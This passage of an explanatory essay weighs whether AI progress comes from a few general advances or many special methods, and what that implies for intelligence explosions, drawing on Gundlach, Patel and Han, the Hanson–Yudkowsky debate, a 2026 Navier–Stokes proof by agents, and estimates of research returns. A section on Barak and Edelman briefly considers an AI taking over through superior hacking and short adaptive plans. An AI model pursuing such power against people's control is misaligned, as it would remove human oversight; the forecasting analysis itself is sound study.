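They first replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with the *LSTM*, a leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward, while a transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. Across the sizes tested, the transformer's advantage grew with size from about 8-fold to 29-fold, while the benefit of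 the later refinements stayed about the same.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column measures each share on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Reduction in computation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
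| Smaller changes together | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360-fold** | **100%** |

This is some of the best evidence for progress through a few general advances, because the transformer is a single design that also works for images and speech. But most of its 352-fold gain is extrapolated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The 2023 figure is for more than 100,000 times as many operations. The total is also smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

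If the estimate is right, most of the transformer's benefit appeared only as developers spent more on computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model, in which an AI's capability is

*T* × (the smaller of *A* and *T*),

where *T* is the training computation and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. With *T* at 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* grows. The paper also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale precisely because computation was growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found a different set of improvements.

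Better training data may have contributed more to progress than better model designs. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han tested this idea on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using combinations of design and text. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

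Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. Many design changes made it possible to train much larger models, an effect that small experiments can't measure. Small models may also benefit more from carefully chosen text, since they have less room to store what they learn.

Most of the collections were selections from the same crawl of the web, so better data did not mainly mean more content in Hanson's sense. Part of the gain came from general filtering methods, such as training a program to predict which pages will improve a model. One collection, the Pile, added medical papers, legal opinions and patents, and did worse than a simpler collection on the test of ordinary English questions. Patel and Han suspect that little of what the models learned from these specialised texts carried over to the test.

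Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars directly on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The general-learner view predicts this spending, because a general training method still needs suitable practice for each skill. Neither Gundlach's group nor Patel and Han measured the gains from reinforcement learning, which have been large since 2024.

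### Short programs and enormous models

The code that defines and trains a language model can be very short. nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 with about 600 lines of Python, or roughly 30 kilobytes. The trained network has 124 million parameters, which take up about 250 megabytes at two bytes each, some 8,000 times as much as the code. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 350 gigabytes, but a network that size needs hardly any more code, because a programmer mainly has to change the numbers that set its size.

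The 600 lines rely on PyTorch, a much longer general library, and companies write far more code to prepare data and coordinate thousands of chips. Even so, the source code is tiny compared with the model.

Yudkowsky's side can therefore point to the program's 600 lines, which contain no grammar, chemistry or law, while Hanson's side can point to the hundreds of megabytes of content the program needs before it can do anything useful.

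A better comparison would count the information each system needs from outside. Someone with AlphaZero's code, the rules of chess and the same random numbers could in principle reproduce its network. All its knowledge of chess strategy came from computation. Reproducing a large language model would also require its training text, which can run to trillions of words and contains much of what people have learned over centuries. AlphaZero therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that a good design can do without human knowledge, while language models support Hanson's claim that broad ability needs a great deal of it. But Hanson had praised Cyc, whose developers entered knowledge by hand, whereas language models learn it from text.

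### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 one reader went through the roughly 700-page Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that events had since tested. Yudkowsky had been right that Cyc was a dead end, and he got slightly more credit for expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains.

Hanson did better on three other points. He had expected AI designs to become more alike, making it easier to reuse what one system had learned in another. He had expected improvements in one system to spread to others, as improvements to the transformer have. He had also put more weight on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a roughly human-level mind, but progress after 2012 depended on enormous increases in computing power. The reader concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall.

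Other people disputed the scores. One argued that Yudkowsky should win the point about sharing, because companies usually train each new model from scratch. Another thought modern papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than modern chips. Several questions had no clear winner. Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that simple designs would work across many domains, but the reader searched the text and found no clear statement of this.

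They also disagreed about how many insights progress had required. In the debate, Yudkowsky had suggested that about ten might separate the AI of the time from superhuman AI, far fewer than Hanson expected. The reader leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. A commenter replied that the main difference was more computation. In later figures from Gundlach and colleagues, two changes account for most of the measured gain, which supports Yudkowsky on the number of insights. But the transformer's advantage was modest until models were trained with more computation, which supports Hanson on the role of computation.

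Another commenter pointed out that a prediction may not have been a real forecast if people can't agree on whether it came true. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how intelligence works, though they show which parts of each position were definite enough to test.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems. One of these successes combined a general model, a lot of computation and the work of specialists. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it.

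OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. On September 1, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof.

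The general model contributed a great deal, because OpenAI used the same model for every problem on its list. The agents also used a great deal of computation, producing about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly as much text as a million books. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

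Two specialists, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the approach. While most of the field relied on computer simulations, they built solutions by hand from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow, but together they produce infinite speed. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but with an outside force that was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to keep the force smooth, and AI appears to have done this.

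Two teams took this step. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working in a private capacity, had spent about a year extending the specialists' method with the help of several language models. They solved the Euler equations with a smooth force in August, and OpenAI acknowledges that they were first. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard of their progress and then adopted the same method. Buckmaster said that almost nobody else he knew was trying this method, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find it in a few days.

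OpenAI says that it started after hearing a rumour, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It also said that the proofs differ significantly. For the Euler equations even the results differ, because an outside force acts on the pair's fluid but not on the agents'. The computer check of the proof settles whether the result is true, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from. The agents could read a stored copy of the web, so they may have found the specialists' published papers without any leak.

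### What famous successes can show

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a general model can help solve a very hard problem that no routine method could solve. It doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, and more than half of those tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The company moved agents away from the other problems before they had a full chance to solve them, so those attempts don't count as clear failures. Grace's warning about selection applies here, because people mostly hear about the problems that AI solved.

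No one can divide the credit into shares, either, because the contributions may multiply, as with the satisfiability solvers. The specialists had not found a smooth force on their own, and the agents might have failed without the specialists' approach, so removing either contribution might have lost the whole result.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, much as the rules of a game determine who has won. Progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee equal progress in other fields. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored a record 170 on its index of mathematical ability. On the matching index for software engineering, the model scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

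## What each answer implies for the pace of AI progress

A breakthrough in mathematics matters far more if it also brings progress in medicine, law and engineering. The three views differ on how often that happens, so they seem to imply different speeds for AI progress as a whole. Some forecasts depend on which view is right, while others depend on how quickly AI research gets harder or how far ahead anyone can predict.

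### How far one advance spreads

Suppose that 100 domains are equally important and that one unit of effort brings one unit of progress in the domain it goes into. If a share *t* of that progress carries over to each of the other 99 domains, the total is

1 + 99*t*.

The total is 1 when *t* is 0, as in a pure patchwork, about 50 when *t* is 0.5, and 100 when *t* is 1, as in the pure single-algorithm view. Even a small *t* raises the total a lot because there are so many domains. When *t* is 0.05, the total is about 6, and five-sixths of it comes from domains that nobody worked on.

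A single value of *t* can't describe real systems, because training on mathematics has improved some of a model's other skills and damaged others. Under the general-learner view, *t* must have at least two values, one near 0 for practice in a domain and one near 1 for improvements to the learning method. If a developer puts a tenth of its effort into the learning method and the rest into practice, the average unit of effort produces 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11 units of progress.

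The online essay that introduced the compact hypothesis used similar reasoning to argue that whether AI can take off rapidly at all depends mainly on whether general intelligence is compact. Its main example was an AI that earns money from accurate predictions, for instance by selling insurance. Each improvement in accuracy is worth less than the last. If the first is worth a million dollars and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds two million. An AI whose improvements stayed in one domain would soon gain little from getting smarter. The essay acknowledged that returns can follow a different pattern in other domains, and can rise steeply in contests where the winner takes most of the prize.

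But this conclusion is too strong. Full transfer to 100 domains would raise the limit from $2 million to $200 million, but each improvement would still be worth half as much as the one before. Transfer makes every advance more valuable, but it makes advances come faster only if each one helps people or AI systems produce the next.

### Why a patchwork need not be slow

A commenter on the essay asked why an AI couldn't learn all the domains in parallel. A person who becomes a surgeon has little time left to become a lawyer, but a company can run many copies of an AI and have each study something different. Once one copy has learned a skill, the company can copy the skill too.

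*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could run 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The estimate is based on the computers generating about 10 trillion tokens a day and a model using about 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of research. Even 2 million researchers would be enough to assign 20,000 to each of 100 domains. If progress in one domain didn't transfer to the others, improving all 100 would take 100 times as much effort as improving one, but not 100 times as long, because the work could be done in parallel.

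Copies help much less when a domain lacks something that thought can't replace. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, even a million AI researchers can't finish it sooner. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction about data. Models get quick, reliable feedback in mathematics and programming, but feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

One slow step can also hold back a whole process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers two necessary steps whose computing requirements add up, where AI can improve only one of them. If each step takes 50 days, even reducing the improvable step to zero cuts the total only from 100 days to 50. The result is what the paper calls a "growth spurt", in which progress is fast for a while and then stalls until someone finds a way to improve the other step.

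If problem-solving requires many special-case methods, progress would be slower mainly in domains where data, experiments or checkable feedback are scarce, and these domains would keep falling further behind mathematics and programming. With a single general method, rapid progress in mathematics and programming would carry over to them.

### Naam's argument that self-improvement stalls

Progress in one domain, AI research, can feed back into itself. Naam had argued that the difficulty of most real-world problems grows much faster than their size, and he thought this feedback loop would stall for the same reason. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his calculation.

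Suppose the work needed to design an AI grows with the square of its intelligence level, and the work an AI can do is proportional to its own level. An AI at level 2, twice the level of the whole team that built it, can do 2 units of work. Designing another level-2 AI takes 4 units, so the best it can design is an AI at level √2, or about 1.4, and each later generation would also be less intelligent than the one before.

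But the same rule would have stopped the team from building the level-2 AI. A team at level 1 can do one unit of work, which is enough to design only a level-1 AI. To reach level 2, it must have worked four times as long. If the level-2 AI gets the same time, it can do 8 units of work and design an AI at level √8, or about 2.8. In a second post, Naam started from the assumption that level 1 can build level 2. Progress then continues, but each step is smaller and the level never passes 4.

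That limit depends on two further assumptions. One is that every generation has the same time and computing power, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes because an intelligent system can acquire more computers. The other is that each generation designs its successor from scratch. In practice, developers keep the code, data and methods they already have, so they might only have to do the additional work. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the square law:

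| Generation | Fixed resources, from scratch | Resources double each time, from scratch | Fixed resources, building on earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 16 | 5.7 |
| Later | Approaches 4 | Keeps doubling | Gains about 1.5 each time |

Naam's ceiling disappears if either assumption changes. But he was right that the square law still rules out runaway growth with fixed resources, because gains of 1.5 levels per generation are a shrinking percentage of the total. For growth to speed up on fixed resources, difficulty has to rise more slowly than the AI's ability to do research.

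Naam offered the square law only as an analogy with chemistry, and nobody has measured such a law for intelligence. The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compared the whole question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires combining several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### The number that decides whether progress speeds up

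Economists compare difficulty with ability using the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Under Naam's square law, doubling quality takes four times as much work, so twice as much work produces half a doubling, and *r* is 0.5.

Suppose that AI does all AI research and that doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour, for example because a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research labour then improves the software enough to more than double the labour again, and progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if *r* is below 1, progress gradually fades.

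Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gave about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after AI had automated the research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for several fields. The most recent estimate is from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which focuses on the computation needed to run an AI on a fixed set of tasks.

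| Estimate | Evidence from | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli cites an older estimate from computer chess of only 0.83.

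Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get an *r* of about 1.4, and started from a first doubling in software efficiency that takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. Their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though researchers often duplicate each other's work. If it only doubled the pace, with the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

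The estimates have serious weaknesses. Most of the ranges include values below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some software, such as the transformer, brought much larger gains on bigger computers, so *r* could be lower on fixed hardware. Researchers also measure effort crudely, for example by counting people who publish papers in a field. Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing data and models are too flawed to settle the dispute, and call for experiments.

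A single number may also be too simple. Tadepalli points out that the usual model treats enough first-year students as equal to one brilliant researcher. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many necessary tasks, and two things must improve quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating:

- AI has to become *capable* of a growing share of the tasks. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do will hold up everything else.
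- AI has to become more *efficient*, meaning that it does more work with the same computing power. Otherwise, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

Using METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete lets it take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an intelligence explosion. Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The patchwork view gives a reason to doubt the capability estimate in particular, because the last few tasks might each need a separate solution.

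*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. It calculates that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent to make the loop self-sustaining. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points on the index, or about 9 per cent per point, and the paper considers their estimate too high. But it expects the gain per point to keep rising as models improve.

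### Computing power and the length of each round

Even a high *r* would not guarantee an explosion, because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Developers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, but a small test may miss an idea that only works at full scale.

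Each round of improvement also takes time. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If training a new model always takes at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, because each round might bring a larger percentage gain than the one before.

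AI research could accelerate even if it relied on many special-case methods rather than a compact general intelligence, because it is a single field with many clear measures of success. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a *narrow* acceleration and describes it as more likely in the near term than a broad one. The rest of the economy would benefit only if the improvements transferred to other domains. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, lists whether they would as an open question.

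The general-learner view suggests that the benefits of AI research would spread to more domains than the patchwork view implies, because that research produces better learning methods. But the benefits would spread fastest to domains where data is plentiful or practice is easy to get.

### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on sudden gains

In *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull far ahead of all others over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. This forecast depends heavily on the single-algorithm view. If intelligence comes mostly from a few deep insights, a project that finds the last of them could improve at almost everything at once.

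Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defended a similar forecast in a 2025 series of essays called *Foom & Doom*. He thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning method that researchers have not yet reproduced, and that today's language models work differently. He expects that once researchers understand the cortex's method, they will need very little further work to get from an unimpressive program to one far beyond human ability. He also expects the more capable program to need much less computing power than today's largest models.

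The uniformity of the cortex gives Byrnes some support, but people also inherit a good deal of structure and take decades to become experts. A compact method would make gains broad but not necessarily sudden. The transformer's advantage, for example, grew over years as developers used more computation. Byrnes can fairly reply that this is weak evidence about a method nobody has found, but then current trends can hardly count against his forecast.

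### Hanson and Drexler on many separate systems

Hanson expects progress to come from many modest improvements. He explained in an interview with AI Impacts why this matters for forecasting. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in about 200 years on average. If it depends on one insight that could come in any year, it has about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. If it depends on thousands of small steps, it will arrive fairly close to the expected date, with plenty of warning.

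Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks much too long. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But the patchwork view alone doesn't imply a long wait, because thousands of small steps can go quickly if enough researchers, human or artificial, work on them in parallel. Hanson's prediction that gains will be gradual and spread across many systems could still be right.

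In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described how AI could progress rapidly even if it consisted of many specialized systems. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job such as designing a circuit or translating a contract. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything, and improve itself quickly, without containing a single all-purpose agent.

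AI development has only partly followed Drexler's picture. Companies do use large teams of AI agents with separate jobs, but the agents are often copies of one general model, which is closer to the general-learner view.

### The limits of long-range planning

Even a very intelligent planner can't plan around events it can't predict. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that this will limit AI's advantage over people. They expect AI to do very well at tasks that people can judge on completion, such as writing software or designing a bridge. But companies and countries are *chaotic*, meaning that small differences now can lead to large differences later, so greater intelligence should help less with plans that take years.

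If the error in a forecast doubles every month, a planner that measures the present a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about ten months further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Faster hardware similarly lets an exponential search look only a few more steps ahead.

Barak and Edelman compare a company whose human chief executive uses AI engineers and advisers with one in which AI does everything. They expect the second company to have no great advantage. As evidence, they cite the test scores of Swedish men at military enlistment. Future chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, the top executives should come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores.

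Critics raised several objections:

- *Other traits can hide the value of intelligence.* Suppose that success depends equally on 16 unrelated traits. The most successful person in a thousand will then average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, even though a higher score always helps. The Swedish scores also can't show what abilities far beyond the human range would do.
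- *Some long-term trends are not chaotic.* Economies and technology have grown for centuries, so a planner can pursue wealth or better tools without predicting exactly what will happen. Barak answered that simple rules capture such trends about as well as complicated ones, which leaves little for a cleverer planner to add.
- *An AI can choose plans that suit it.* If it is much better than people at hacking or engineering, it can string together short projects and revise its plan after each one.

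The last objection seems the strongest, since an agent that can respond quickly has less need to predict. Barak and Edelman also wrote before reinforcement learning had much success outside games. Its later successes in mathematics and programming came mainly on tasks with checkable answers, where Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well.

Their forecast doesn't depend on the three views. Chaos would limit a single powerful algorithm as much as a collection of special methods.

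### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. He argues that such a large claim needs very strong evidence because rapid growth often levels off. For example, researchers in 1960 fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

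Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. He thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, since easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

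But these figures alone can't show that self-improvement would fade. Chips improved steadily for decades while research got harder, because the research workforce and its budgets grew fast enough to compensate. AI research differs because its results can add to its own workforce, and *r* measures whether they add enough to offset the growing difficulty. The central estimates of 1.07 to 1.89 suggest that they might, but the evidence is too weak to dismiss Thorstad's doubts.

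His argument is stronger against unlimited growth than against a large temporary acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. But if progress were ten times as fast for even one year, the world would have to adapt to a decade of AI progress in that year.

Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process gets only ten times faster. The strength of this part of his argument depends on which of the three views is right. A single general method might improve every step together, while a collection of special-case methods is more likely to leave some steps unimproved.

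### Observations that would distinguish the forecasts

Fast progress alone would not separate these forecasts, because a patchwork with enough copies of AI could also advance quickly. More informative evidence would come from what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same:

| Forecast | Depends on the three views? | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
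| Sudden gains from a compact core | Yes | One new method brings large gains in nearly every domain within months, with little extra data or computing power | Researchers find the method behind human learning, but it still needs years of development and practice in each domain |
| Gradual gains from many small improvements | Mostly | Removing any one improvement makes little difference, and each new domain needs its own | A single change to a general model puts it far ahead in most domains |
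| Rapid progress through many separate services | Partly | Specialised services regularly beat one general system that has the same computing budget | One general system does better at most jobs for the same cost |
| Little advantage in long-range planning | No | Over several years, companies run by AI do no better than those whose human managers have AI advisers | Companies run by AI do consistently better over several years |
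| No sustained acceleration | Partly, through bottlenecks | AI does most AI research, but progress slows once computing power and staff stop growing | Progress keeps speeding up although computing power and staff stay the same |
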